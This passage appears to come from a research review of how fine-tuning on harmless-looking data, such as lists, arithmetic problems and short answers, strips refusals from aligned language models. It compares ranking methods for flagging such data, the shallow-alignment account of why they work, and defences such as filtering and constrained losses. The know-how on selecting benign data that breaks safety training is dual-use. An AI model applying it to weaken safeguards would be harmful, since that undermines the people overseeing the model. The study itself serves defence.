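The original model's rate was 0%, and training on the 100 openly harmful examples raised it to 65.8%. The most dangerous Alpaca examples were about as damaging. He and colleagues stress that the examples selected by representation matching raised the rate slightly more than the harmful data did, but the difference probably has little to do with refusal. Measured by keyword search, the models trained on harmful data and on either Alpaca selection all failed to refuse about 95% of the requests. They differed in how often the judge gave the resulting answers the top score.

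Adding refusals to the score made a large difference, as the results for the two ends of each ranking show.

| Gradient ranking | Alpaca, top 100 | Alpaca, bottom 100 | Dolly, top 100 | Dolly, bottom 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers only | 46.6% | 53.1% | 4.9% | 47.9% |
| Harmful answers minus refusals | 66.5% | 3.8% | 53.3% | 17.5% |

With the one-sided score, the Alpaca examples that should have been safest broke the model at least as badly as those that should have been most dangerous. On Dolly the ranking was upside down, and its top 100 did less damage than random examples. He and colleagues call this surprising and suspect a confounding factor that the score does not capture. The illustration suggests what it could be. Candidates B and C are equally dangerous, and a one-sided score sends one to the top and the other to the bottom. (When Guo and colleagues later found that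 low-ranked Alpaca examples still broke safety, one of their two rankings used this one-sided score.)

The two-sided score did not fully solve the problem. Fine-tuning on the 100 Dolly examples it ranked lowest gave an attack success rate of 17.5%, about twice the rate for randomly chosen examples. Examples at either end of a ranking tend to be similar, and training on 100 similar examples may change a model more than training on a varied sample. But the standard deviation for the bottom set was 12 percentage points, so chance could also explain the gap.

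The choice of reference examples also affects the results. In a separate check, the top 100 gave an ASR of 54.8% with ten harmful reference examples but 17.1% with five. When ten hate-speech examples replaced the illegal-activity ones, the ASR was between 24.1% and 40.2%, depending on which refusals made up the other reference set. Guan and colleagues object to the method because of this dependence. Their objection is fair, because a company screening its data could not tell in advance which ten examples to use.

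### Other models and other groups

The selected examples might be dangerous only for the model used to select them, because a gradient depends on the model and its current weights. He and colleagues trained three other models on the Alpaca examples they had selected with the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model.

| Model trained | Random | Representation matching | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
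| Llama 2 chat, 7B (used for selection) | 13.0% | 71.0% | 66.5% |
| Llama 2 chat, 13B | 28.8% | 71.8% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3 chat, 8B | 25.9% | 57.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemma instruct, 7B | 34.2% | 49.3% | 48.8% |

The selected examples did more damage than random ones in every model, but the ratio fell from about five in the first model to less than one and a half in Gemma. Much of that decline occurred because random examples harmed the other models far more than they harmed the first.

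Fine-tuning on the Dolly examples selected by representation matching gave an ASR of 31.8% in the model used to select them and 63.1% in the 13-billion-parameter model, which played no part in the selection. Both methods seem to pick up some property of the text itself to which many aligned models are vulnerable, since a close match with one model's internal representations should not produce about twice the ASR in another model. The property may be format, because lists and arithmetic problems are common among the selected examples.

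Guan and colleagues repeated the two-sided selection on the same Llama 2 model but tested the model on HEx-PHI, with GPT-4 as the judge. After training on the selected examples, the mean harmfulness score was 3.52 for Alpaca and 3.40 for Dolly. Random examples gave scores of 1.13 and 1.21, and openly harmful examples gave 3.55. This is a strong replication because it used different test requests and a different judge.

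Results for newer models are mixed. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three of them with LoRA on the selected Alpaca examples. Mean AdvBench scores were only 1.20 for Llama 3.2 3B, 1.59 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.04 for Qwen3 4B. LoRA may partly explain these low scores, since the selected examples also did little damage to Llama 3.2 3B when Springer and colleagues used it.

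However, LoRA does not always protect a model. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ranked both datasets by the two-sided score and used LoRA to train three models for three epochs on the top or bottom 1,000 examples. The table shows the share of answers to DirectHarm4, a collection of direct harmful requests, that Llama Guard 3 judged harmful.

| Model | Dataset | Before training | Random 1,000 | Top 1,000 | Bottom 1,000 |
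|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Alpaca | 12.8% | 36.8% | 51.3% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Dolly | 12.8% | 37.0% | 79.3% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca | 11.0% | 26.3% | 28.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dolly | 11.0% | 21.5% | 75.8% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Alpaca | 9.5% | 26.3% | 37.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Dolly | 9.5% | 26.8% | 72.5% | 46.5% |

The top examples did more damage than the bottom ones in all six comparisons, so the score still helps predict which examples are more harmful to newer models. It separates them less cleanly than it did for Llama 2. On Alpaca with Llama 3.1, the top 1,000 did barely more damage than a random sample. On Dolly, the bottom 1,000 did more damage than a random sample for all three models, so the earlier Dolly result is less likely to be due to chance.

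### Arithmetic problems

The two methods differ most clearly on GSM8K. He and colleagues trained Llama 2 on sets of 100 GSM8K problems. Random sets gave an attack success rate of 41.0%, much higher than for random examples from Alpaca or Dolly. With gradient matching, the top 100 problems gave 53.4% and the bottom 100 gave 19.4%. Representation matching ranked the problems backwards, with 18.3% for its top 100 and 47.3% for its bottom 100.

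They attribute this failure to the weak link between representations and weight updates. It may also matter that the method takes its representation from the last token. In a GSM8K solution, that token is part of the final number, and its hidden state may contain little information about how the solution begins. If the opening of an answer is what displaces a refusal, the last token's hidden state is a poor basis for identifying harmful examples.

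A developer could use the gradient ranking to train on only the low-scoring problems and keep more of the model's refusals. He et al. report similar accuracy on 500 test problems whichever set they used: 21.0% after training on the random or top-ranked problems and 19.2% after the bottom-ranked ones. But the model already solved 18.4% before fine-tuning, so the bottom-ranked set raised accuracy by only 0.8 points, compared with 2.6 for the others. With standard deviations of one to two points, the 0.8-point gain is too small to tell whether the model learned anything from that set. The ASR figures are also noisy, with standard deviations of 17.5 points for the random problems and 16.0 for the bottom-ranked ones.

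### Removing the dangerous examples

These experiments show that 100 examples can do a great deal of damage when a model trains only on them and sees each one five times, but not that a small part of a dataset does most of the damage when a model trains on all of it. In one pass through all of Alpaca, the same examples would make up about 0.2% of the data, and the other examples might well weaken their effect. When Guan and colleagues trained a model on examples chosen by the two-sided score and then on ordinary data, the harmfulness fell much faster than it did with the examples from their own method.

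The direct test is to remove the high-scoring examples and train on the rest. He and colleagues did not try this on a full dataset, but Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 random examples from each dataset and removed the 20% with the highest two-sided scores before training. The figures are again shares of harmful answers to DirectHarm4.

| Model | Dataset | Before training | All 10,000 examples | Top 20% removed |
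|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 60.3% |

(The study also covers Dolly with the other two models, but two rows of figures for Llama 3 also appear under Qwen2.5, probably because of a copying error.) Removing the top fifth prevented about half of the rise for Llama 3, where the rise was small, and between 3% and 19% of it in the other three cases. If the top fifth had caused most of the rise, removing it should have prevented far more.

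Reddy and colleagues ran a similar test on Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 training examples that, unlike the filtered Alpaca, includes many refusals. They removed the 20% with the highest two-sided scores, trained on the rest and attacked the resulting models with GCG, a method that searches for a string of characters that gets a harmful request past a model's refusals. Compared with training on the full collection, this lowered the ASR from 47.7% to 46.3% for Qwen3 1.7B, from 38.0% to 35.3% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 11.7% to 9.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, but raised it from 48.3% to 49.0% for Olmo 2 1B. For Llama 3.1 8B, removing a random 20% worked almost as well, with an ASR of 9.7%.

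These results are evidence against this particular score more than against the idea of dangerous examples, because another gradient score did better with the same budget. When Reddy and colleagues used gradients over whole answers instead of the first ten tokens, the rate for Qwen3 1.7B fell to 37.0%. Zhang and colleagues also blame the ten-token limit and argue that much of the relevant signal comes later in the answer.

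Surprisingly, the better score compared each example only with unsafe answers. It had the weakness that candidate A illustrates, removing about 40% of two subsets made largely for safety training, twice the average rate. The models still became harder to attack. This does not refute the case for a second reference set, because the method also replaced the ten harmful examples with 43,469 and grouped them into clusters instead of averaging them into one vector. But it suggests that a score may need refusals only when it uses short openings and a single average.

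### From resemblance to cause

Even a perfect ranking would not prove that the examples do damage because they resemble harmful ones. The measured resemblance is very small. He et al. report an average cosine similarity with the harmful gradients of 0.05 for lists and 0.01 for GSM8K, compared with about −0.04 for random examples.

These numbers are too large to be noise. Two random directions in a space of 7 billion dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.00001, and the five random samples differed from one another by only a few thousandths. But the cosines seem too small to explain the damage. To first order, a step with a cosine of 0.05 lowers the loss on harmful answers by a twentieth as much as an equally long step along the harmful gradient. Yet the selected Alpaca examples, many of them lists, did as much damage as openly harmful data.

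A defender of the view could reply that refusals are so easily lost that a twentieth of the push from harmful data is enough. The speed with which ten harmful examples undo safety training makes that plausible. But the cosines for random examples are harder to explain. A negative cosine means that the first step should make harmful answers slightly less probable, yet 25 steps on random Alpaca examples raised the ASR from 0% to 13.0%. Refusals could be losing probability faster than harmful answers, which the two-sided score might show, but He and colleagues do not report average two-sided scores for these sets.

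The score is also computed before training starts, so strictly it describes only the first step, after which the weights and gradients change. This matters less for the most dangerous examples. In one check, training on the top 100 gave an ASR of 48.8% after five steps and 54.8% after 25, so most of the damage came while the original gradients were probably still a reasonable approximation.

The training settings mattered more for the supposedly safe examples. One epoch on the bottom 100 gave an ASR of 7.3% with batches of 20 and 23.5% with batches of 10. On GSM8K, the top-ranked problems also did much more damage in batches of 10 or 20 than in batches of 50. He et al. think small batches suit their method because it scores examples one at a time. But with the number of epochs fixed, smaller batches also mean more training steps, which could cause the damage regardless of what the examples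 resemble.

One could test the causal claim by replacing the ten harmful reference answers with ten harmless ones of the same length and layout, such as instructions for changing a tyre. If fine-tuning on the examples closest to those reduced the model's safety just as much, the harmfulness of the original reference answers would not explain the effect, and the methods would be selecting examples by their style.

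## Other ways to rank harmless examples by risk

If gradient and representation matching select examples by style, harmful reference answers may not be needed to find risky data. Guan and colleagues ranked examples without them. They suspect that the risky examples are outliers. They reason that safety training leaves a model with a range of text it handles safely, and that harmful examples fall outside that range. Some harmless examples may fall outside it too, and training on them could push the weights out of the region where the model refuses.

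### Outliers

Gradient matching estimates how much a training step on example $z$ lowers the loss on a harmful example. Guan and colleagues put $z$ itself in the harmful example's place:

$$\text{self-influence}(z) = g(z)\cdot g(z) = \lVert g(z)\rVert^2.$$

*Self-influence* is thus the squared length of an example's gradient. It tends to be high when the model predicts the answer badly, which makes it useful for finding mislabelled training data.

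Over 90% of the 100 examples with the highest self-influence had very short answers. One Dolly question is which Henry Mancini record won a Grammy in 1961, and the answer is "Moon River". Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain part of this bias in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. The first token of an answer is hard to predict, and models give a low probability to an answer ending after a few words, so both produce a high loss. The researchers' software averages the loss over the answer's tokens, so these two high losses raise the average more when the answer is short.

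Averaging would give short answers higher scores even if every token were equally hard. Suppose each of an answer's $n$ tokens contributes a gradient of length $s$, and these gradients are at right angles to one another. Their average then has squared length $s^2/n$, so a 4-token answer scores 25 times as high as a 100-token answer.

Guan and colleagues correct for length with the score

$$\text{score}(z) = \log\left(\lVert g(z)\rVert^2 + 1\right) + \log(n + 1).$$

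Adding the logarithms of self-influence and answer length ranks examples by roughly the product of the two, $n\lVert g(z)\rVert^2$, which cancels the $1/n$ in the idealised case. The paper's own reason for using logarithms is more practical. Self-influence ranges from about 100 to 1,000,000 and answer length only up to about 1,000, and logarithms bring them to similar scales. With the correction, the fine-tuned models were also much more useful. Their scores on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation scored out of 10, rose from 1.60 to 3.85 with Alpaca and from 1.58 to 3.48 with Dolly.

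Training the Llama 2 chat model on the 100 examples ranked highest by self-influence in each dataset raised its mean harmfulness score on HEx-PHI from 1.18 to 3.47 for Alpaca and 3.71 for Dolly. Training on random examples gave scores of 1.13 and 1.21. Gradient matching gave similar results to self-influence in the same study, but self-influence uses no harmful answers or refusals. Resemblance to harmful text therefore can't be the only useful sign of a risky example.

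However, self-influence measures the length of an example's gradient and ignores its direction, so two examples with equally long gradients get the same score even if one strengthens refusals and the other weakens them. This hardly mattered in Guan and colleagues' experiments because they had removed refusals from both datasets, but it could matter a lot for a company whose data contain refusals.

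### Tight clusters and the original safety data

Hsiung and colleagues looked for examples that closely resemble one another, which seems like the opposite of looking for outliers. They used the Llama 2 chat model's representations to sort the Alpaca examples into 20 groups of near neighbours. Each group corresponded to a question format. They then trained the model on 100 random examples from a group made up of lists. By their measure, this damaged safety 15.7% more than training on the 100 Alpaca examples that most resembled harmful ones. Training on a tight group from Dolly did 16.3% more damage.

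They conclude that similarity within the training data is dangerous in itself. But they picked the list group knowing that He and colleagues had found many lists among the riskiest examples. Training on several of the other 19 groups would show whether similarity or the list format makes the model less safe.

The outlier and cluster hypotheses are compatible, because both could identify data that move the weights a long way. Outliers have long gradients individually, and the gradients of similar examples add up. If 20 examples in a batch have identical gradients, their average is as long as each of them. If the gradients are equally long but at right angles to one another, the average is $1/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.22, times as long as each.

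Hsiung and colleagues also propose that fine-tuning does more damage when the new data resemble the original safety data. To test this, they ranked their 7,774 safety examples by average similarity to each fine-tuning task's examples, then aligned separate copies of the pretrained Llama 2 on the most similar, the least similar or a random selection. They then trained each model for three epochs on Alpaca or on the SamSum dialogue summaries. The table gives the share of the 7-billion-weight models' answers to HEx-PHI that a moderation model classified as unsafe.

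| Fine-tuning data | Safety examples | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5,000 | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Alpaca | 1,000 | 48.3% | 56.3% | 45.3% |
| SamSum | 5,000 | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| SamSum | 1,000 | 55.0% | 48.7% | 47.7% |

With 1,000 safety examples, the random selection did worst after fine-tuning on Alpaca. If similarity were the cause of weaker refusals, the random selection should have come between the other two. Hsiung and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 and two Gemma 2 models, and the random selection did worst in five of the eight Alpaca comparisons. The most similar selection did worst in all eight SamSum comparisons.

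The least similar selection did best in all 16 comparisons, so choosing dissimilar safety data seems to help. But some of the advantage existed before fine-tuning. The largest reported gap for Llama 2 is 10.3 points, for the larger model, aligned with 5,000 safety examples and fine-tuned on SamSum. Before fine-tuning, models aligned on similar data already gave unsafe answers 6.3 points more often on average than those aligned on dissimilar data.

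The number of safety examples mattered more than their similarity. The 7-billion-weight model aligned on all 7,774 examples gave 32.3% unsafe answers after fine-tuning on Alpaca, compared with 41.3% for 5,000 random examples and 56.3% for 1,000. These runs also give some evidence on whether refusal is fragile because developers teach it with few examples. Fine-tuning raised the share of unsafe answers by 29.0, 34.7 and 34.7 points respectively. More safety examples made the model safer both before and after fine-tuning, but only slightly reduced the increase.

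Gradient matching treats closeness to refusals as a sign that an example is safe, whereas Hsiung and colleagues hypothesize that closeness to the safety data, which consist of refusals, is dangerous. These views don't directly contradict each other, since one method compares gradients and the other representations, and Hsiung and colleagues varied the safety data instead of the customer's. But a developer who followed both would get conflicting advice about an example that resembles a refusal.

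### Drift towards a danger direction

Wang and colleagues start from how training changes a model's weights. They fine-tuned an aligned model on 3,000 unsafe answers and subtracted its original weights from the result. The difference is the *danger direction*, $V_{\text{danger}}$, and they made one version from the BeaverTails dataset and another from Aegis. To get a *safety direction*, $V_{\text{safety}}$, they trained the model with DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers and again subtracted the original weights.

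They then trained three models with LoRA on 5,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly and measured how far the weights had moved along each direction after $t$ steps:

$$p(t) = (\theta_t - \theta_0)\cdot\frac{V}{\lVert V\rVert}.$$

In all six combinations, the weights moved steadily along both danger directions and hardly at all along the safety direction. For Qwen3 8B on Dolly, most of the drift came early. As $p$ rose from 0 to 6, the model's safety rating, given by a separate model, fell only from about 5 to 4. The rating then dropped below 1, even though the drift had slowed.

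The late collapse resembles the one that Springer and colleagues predict, but the rapid early drift does not. On their account, training should enter the sensitive directions slowly and then speed up. (The two sets of directions may differ, since theirs come from curvature.)

Some of the drift may also be unrelated to danger. Wang and colleagues made the danger direction by ordinary fine-tuning on requests and answers, which is also how models are trained on Alpaca. Both could move the weights in the same direction simply because the model is adapting to a new style of answer. Steering the original model along the danger direction did make it less safe, so the direction contains something harmful. Comparing the drift with a direction made by ordinary fine-tuning on refusals would show how much of the overlap is generic.

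To score a single example, they calculate the change $\Delta W_m(z)$ that one training step on it would make to each weight matrix $m$, scale the change to length 1 and compare it with the two directions:

$$\text{score}(z) = \sum_m \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert \Delta W_m(z)\rVert}\cdot\left(\hat V_{\text{danger},m} - \hat V_{\text{safety},m}\right).$$

The hats mark directions scaled to length 1, which removes the bias towards short answers. The method is close to two-sided gradient matching, but its reference directions come from complete training runs instead of the first gradients of ten examples.

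They tested the score on five sets of 1,000 examples, from the riskiest to the safest, and trained a separate model on each. The test requests came from CategoricalHarmfulQA, and Llama Guard 3 judged the answers. For Qwen3 8B on Dolly with the BeaverTails danger direction, the attack success rate was 71%, 29%, 10%, 7% and 3%. The rate fell at every step in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and danger direction.

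That record makes the score look somewhat better than it is, because Wang and colleagues partly fitted the score to the results it was supposed to predict. Gradients depend on the current weights, so they computed them at points where the model's safety was especially sensitive. To find these points for the danger direction, they first fine-tuned the model on harmless data and saved it at intervals. They normally used the most sensitive point, but in three of the 12 combinations it did not predict the damage consistently, so they switched to the third or fourth.

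### Tracing the loss to documents

Computing a gradient for every example becomes expensive when a dataset has hundreds of thousands of them. Reddy and colleagues made it cheap enough to rank the whole of Tulu 3. They compute gradients only for the last four blocks of the network. For each weight matrix there, they use random projection to compress the gradient to a grid of 32 by 32 numbers, then approximate the grid by the product of two vectors, $u$ and $v$. This leaves 64 numbers per matrix instead of 1,024. The similarity of a training example $z$ to an unsafe answer $z'$ is

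$$s(z, z') = \sum_\ell \left(u_\ell(z)\cdot u_\ell(z')\right)\left(v_\ell(z)\cdot v_\ell(z')\right),$$

where $\ell$ runs over the weight matrices. It equals the dot product of the two approximated gradients.

They first tried the method on emergent misalignment, where the cause is known. They tested whether, given a misaligned model's harmful answers, the score was higher for the insecure code that had caused them than for similar secure code. In random pairs of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one scored higher 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4% for a Qwen model, compared with 50% by chance. For the same models before the insecure-code training, the figures were 43.1% and 55.2%. The link was clear only after the training, which is discouraging for a method meant to screen data in advance.

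The high-scoring examples in Tulu 3 vary. In one mathematics subset, solutions with Python code that crashes were flagged 1.71 times as often as the average example. In another subset, simple requests to write a Python function were flagged 1.74 times as often. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may reinforce immediate compliance, but they stress that these patterns are only correlations.

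### How far the rankings agree

Wang and colleagues ran their five-set test on several rival rankings, including LARF, a refinement of representation matching introduced in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025). LARF looks for the layer on which refusal depends most by making each layer's weights slightly larger or smaller and counting how the number of refusals changes. It then scores each example by its similarity to harmful answers at that layer, minus its similarity to refusals.

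Another method used a ready-made reward model to rate how harmful the text of each request and answer is. The table shows the ASR after training on the set ranked riskiest minus the ASR after training on the set ranked safest, in percentage points. A good ranking produces a large positive gap.

| Ranking | Qwen3 8B, Dolly | Qwen3 8B, Alpaca | Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | Llama 2 7B, Dolly | Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | Average |
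|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift score, BeaverTails | 68.7 | 47.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 44.9 | 29.8 | 55.3 |
| Drift score, Aegis | 42.5 | 38.4 | 62.5 | 41.1 | 43.3 | 38.9 | 44.5 |
| Reward model | 54.4 | 43.8 | 47.5 | 54.4 | 44.4 | 18.2 | 43.8 |
| LARF | 83.1 | 11.8 | 50.2 | 59.8 | −0.4 | −1.6 | 33.8 |
| Gradient matching | −12.2 | −3.5 | 39.6 | 6.4 | 10.5 | −0.7 | 6.7 |
| Self-influence, corrected for length | 27.5 | −22.9 | −4.7 | 38.4 | 1.8 | −1.1 | 6.5 |
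| Representation matching | −16.0 | 6.2 | 23.3 | −22.0 | 2.7 | 9.5 | 0.6 |

The most surprising result in the table is that the reward model did about as well as the drift score with the Aegis direction, without any information about the model to be trained. Li and colleagues, among others, hold that content filters miss the risky examples because they look harmless. A graded rating may pick up something that a yes-or-no filter does not. A more mundane explanation is that the published versions of Alpaca and Dolly contain some harmful material, which Wang and colleagues do not describe removing. If the reward model ranked that material as the riskiest, part of the damage came from harmful data.

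Gradient matching and self-influence did poorly even on Llama 2, where they had worked so well before. This time, fine-tuning used 1,000 examples instead of 100 and LoRA instead of full-parameter training. Guan and colleagues had already found that the damage from their selected examples peaks at 50 to 100 examples and then declines. Both methods may find a few very damaging examples but be useless for ranking the rest.

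The rankings select different examples. On Alpaca with Qwen3 8B, the set that self-influence ranked safest was the most damaging of its five, with an ASR of 25.8%. The set that the drift score ranked safest had an ASR of about 3%. Uncorrected self-influence favours very short answers, and gradient matching favours lists and arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues score examples by how far they push a model towards compliance, and their top examples were mainly open-ended questions with longer answers.

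Some rankings carry over from one model to another. The examples that Guan and colleagues selected with Llama 2 7B also made Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models less safe. Wang and colleagues ranked Dolly with Qwen3 8B and used the ranking to train Qwen3 32B, which had an ASR of 28.9% after training on the riskiest set and 2.0% after the safest. When they used the same kind of ranking for Llama 3.1 8B, the riskiest set gave an ASR of about 80%, similar to the riskiest set from Llama's own ranking. But the supposedly safest set gave 28.0%, compared with 4.7% for the safest set from Llama's own ranking.

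The methods differ widely in how much compute and setup they need. LARF needs no gradients, and ranked Alpaca for Llama 3.1 in half an hour with 18.4 gigabytes of GPU memory. Reddy and colleagues processed Tulu 3 in about an hour on eight H100 processors, partly because they used a model of only 0.6 billion weights. The drift score takes the most work, because it requires separate training runs for the danger and safety directions and a trial run on harmless data before it can score any examples.

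### Removing the flagged examples

A developer who filters training data wants to know whether a model trained on the rest stays safe and useful. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of Tulu 3 closest to unsafe answers and compared this with three other ways to remove 20%: at random, by a language model's safety ratings of the text, and by two-sided gradient matching, which worked less well for every model. The table shows the ASR of the GCG attack, averaged over three training runs.

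| Model | Nothing removed | Random 20% | Lowest-rated text | Closest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

Their own filter did best for every model, though they had used only a small Qwen model to rank the data. It also lowered by three to seven points the success rate of a second attack, which spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation. The models remained about as useful. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, solved 67.5% of GSM8K problems, compared with 68.5% without filtering, and it refused harmless requests slightly less often.

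For Llama 3.2 1B, the ASR fell steadily to 30.3% as the share of data removed rose to 20%, but at 40% it rose again to 39.0%, slightly worse than with no filtering. One reason may be that the filter discards refusals, such as a plain one-sentence refusal of a request for illegal pornography, along with the risky material.

These results do not show how much of the safety loss the filter prevents, because Reddy and colleagues do not report the ASR before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues' results allow a better estimate. They removed examples from a coding dataset, chosen either by LARF or at random, then trained models on the rest and tested them on DirectHarm4.

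| Model | Before training | Random filter | LARF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.3% | 28.0% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.3% | 14.5% | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.3% | 37.5% | 31.5% |

Where coding data did substantial damage, LARF prevented about a third of it for Llama 3 and a fifth for Qwen2.5. Coding ability was the same as or slightly better than with the random filter. With mathematics data, LARF made a difference of less than a point for either Llama model.

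## The view that new answer openings displace refusals

The rankings often picked out lists, arithmetic and very short answers. These have little in common by subject, but none begins the way an aligned model's answers normally do. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. If so, teaching a model new ways to begin its answers could remove its refusals, even if it still recognises harmful requests.

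For a harmful request $x$ and a harmful answer $h$, the probability of the answer is

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_{\le k} \mid x)\; p(h_{>k} \mid x, h_{\le k}),$$

where $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens and $h_{>k}$ is the rest. Safety training can make this product tiny by lowering only the first factor. Qi and colleagues call such training *shallow*, and they see two reasons why it would stop there. People who write example refusals do not start them with half a harmful answer. And in RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets no practice at stopping after one.

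### Aligned and pretrained models, token by token

To test this, they paired the HEx-PHI requests with harmful answers from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. At each token of these answers, they measured the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of an aligned model and its pretrained version. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later.

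The Llama 2 chat model began 96.1% of its answers to HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained Llama 2 had no safety training, but forcing it to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. The chat model gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time when its answer had to start with the first five tokens of a harmful one.

This is good evidence that the opening of an answer largely determines the rest. It does not show that refusal is unusually shallow. Qi and colleagues note that Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues had found that aligned and pretrained models also differ less and less over the course of answers unrelated to safety.

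### How "1." can displace "I"

A made-up example shows how training on harmless lists could displace refusals. Suppose an aligned model can begin its answer to a harmful request only with "I", "Sorry" or "1.". The rest of the answer is harmful 1% of the time after "I" or "Sorry", but 90% of the time after "1.", because the natural continuation is a first step. Training on harmless lists makes "1." more likely relative to the other openings, and some of this change carries over to harmful requests because the model uses the same weights for both.

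| First token | Before training | "1." gains 50-fold on the others | "1." gains 400-fold on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 95% | 64% | 19% |
| "Sorry" | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| "1." | 1% | 34% | 80% |
| Chance of a harmful answer | 2% | 31% | 72% |

The training data need not contain a harmful request or a refusal. "I" loses probability only because other openings gain it and the probabilities must add up to 1. The change can look sudden if the model always chooses the most probable token, as in the experiments by He and colleagues. Such a model would keep refusing this request until "1." became more probable than "I", then stop refusing altogether.

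Qi and colleagues hypothesize, based on the size of the gradients, that learning new openings for harmless requests also displaces refusals of harmful ones, but this is uncertain. On ordinary requests, the Llama 2 chat model gives a very high probability to openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but answers in a task dataset usually start directly with the summary or database query. The model gives those first tokens a low probability, so they produce large gradients. Qi and colleagues measured the gradients on SamSum and on SQL Create Context, a dataset of database queries, and found them much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones.

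Most of the safety loss came within the first ten steps of fine-tuning, which fits this view. More than 600 steps on SQL Create Context raised the model's attack success rate on HEx-PHI from 1.5% to 14.9%, but the rate had already reached 13.6% after ten steps. On SamSum it was 22.1% after ten steps and 25.5% at the end. Any slow start of the kind that Springer and colleagues predict would have to fit within those ten steps. But early steps often change a model most, whatever the data, so the timing alone does not show that the new openings are the cause.

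### A loss that protects the first tokens

Qi and colleagues then designed a fine-tuning loss that holds the opening in place:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{p_\theta(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})}{p_{\text{aligned}}(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})}\right).$$

Here $a_t$ is the target token at position $t$, $p_{\text{aligned}}$ is its probability under the original model, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The gradient is the ordinary gradient times a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the target token's probability rises above its original value. The weight shrinks faster when $\beta_t$ is larger. They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. When a token's probability has risen tenfold, its weight is about 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four and 0.89 later in the answer.

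They also used *warm-up*, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Without it, the loss offers no protection at the start, when all the weights are still 1. The table gives the ASR on HEx-PHI for the Llama 2 chat model, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Training data | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, warm-up | Constrained loss | Constrained loss, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
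| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from the constraint. That is true for the harmful examples, but on the harmless datasets warm-up alone did nearly as well as both together. On SamSum, the constraint without warm-up achieved almost nothing. Warm-up shrinks the update to every token alike, so its success fits the idea that oversized early steps do the damage without showing that the openings are to blame. The best evidence for the openings is the result for SQL Create Context, where the constraint worked by itself. (The aligned Gemma 7B barely lost any safety on these datasets, so it offers no test.)

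Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, retested the constrained loss on newer models, using task data in which a tenth of the examples were harmful. After training on the GSM8K mix, Llama 3.1 8B had an ASR of 61.3% on the StrongREJECT benchmark with the constraint and 81.5% without it. The constraint worked better for Gemma 2 9B, where the rates were 26.5% and 89.5%, but it stopped Qwen2.5 7B from learning the mathematics at all. Their method, which protects about 50 words typical of refusals at every position in the answer, lowered Llama's rate to 1.0%. Protecting the first five tokens therefore isn't always enough, at least when some of the data are harmful.

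### Lists, mathematics and very short answers

He and colleagues tested the effect of format more directly. They used keywords to find requests in Alpaca that ask for a list or a calculation, then fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 100 random examples of each kind. They also took 100 random examples and rewrote the answers as lists, for instance by putting "1." in front. The table gives the ASR on AdvBench, with the standard deviation in brackets.

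| 100 Alpaca examples | ASR |
|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% (8.6) |
| Random lists | 39.4% (7.0) |
| Random mathematics | 56.3% (10.0) |
| The random examples, rewritten as lists | 55.5% (5.4) |

The rewriting experiment comes close to showing that format causes the damage, because the requests and most of the content stayed the same. The mean harmfulness score also rose from 1.6 to 3.4, which is far too much to come only from the judge giving harmful answers a 5 instead of a 4 because they look like instructions.

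The rewritten examples did more damage than real lists, probably because a model trained on them has to learn to begin with "1." whatever the request. A model trained on real lists can instead learn to write a list when someone asks for one, and that habit should spread less easily to harmful requests.

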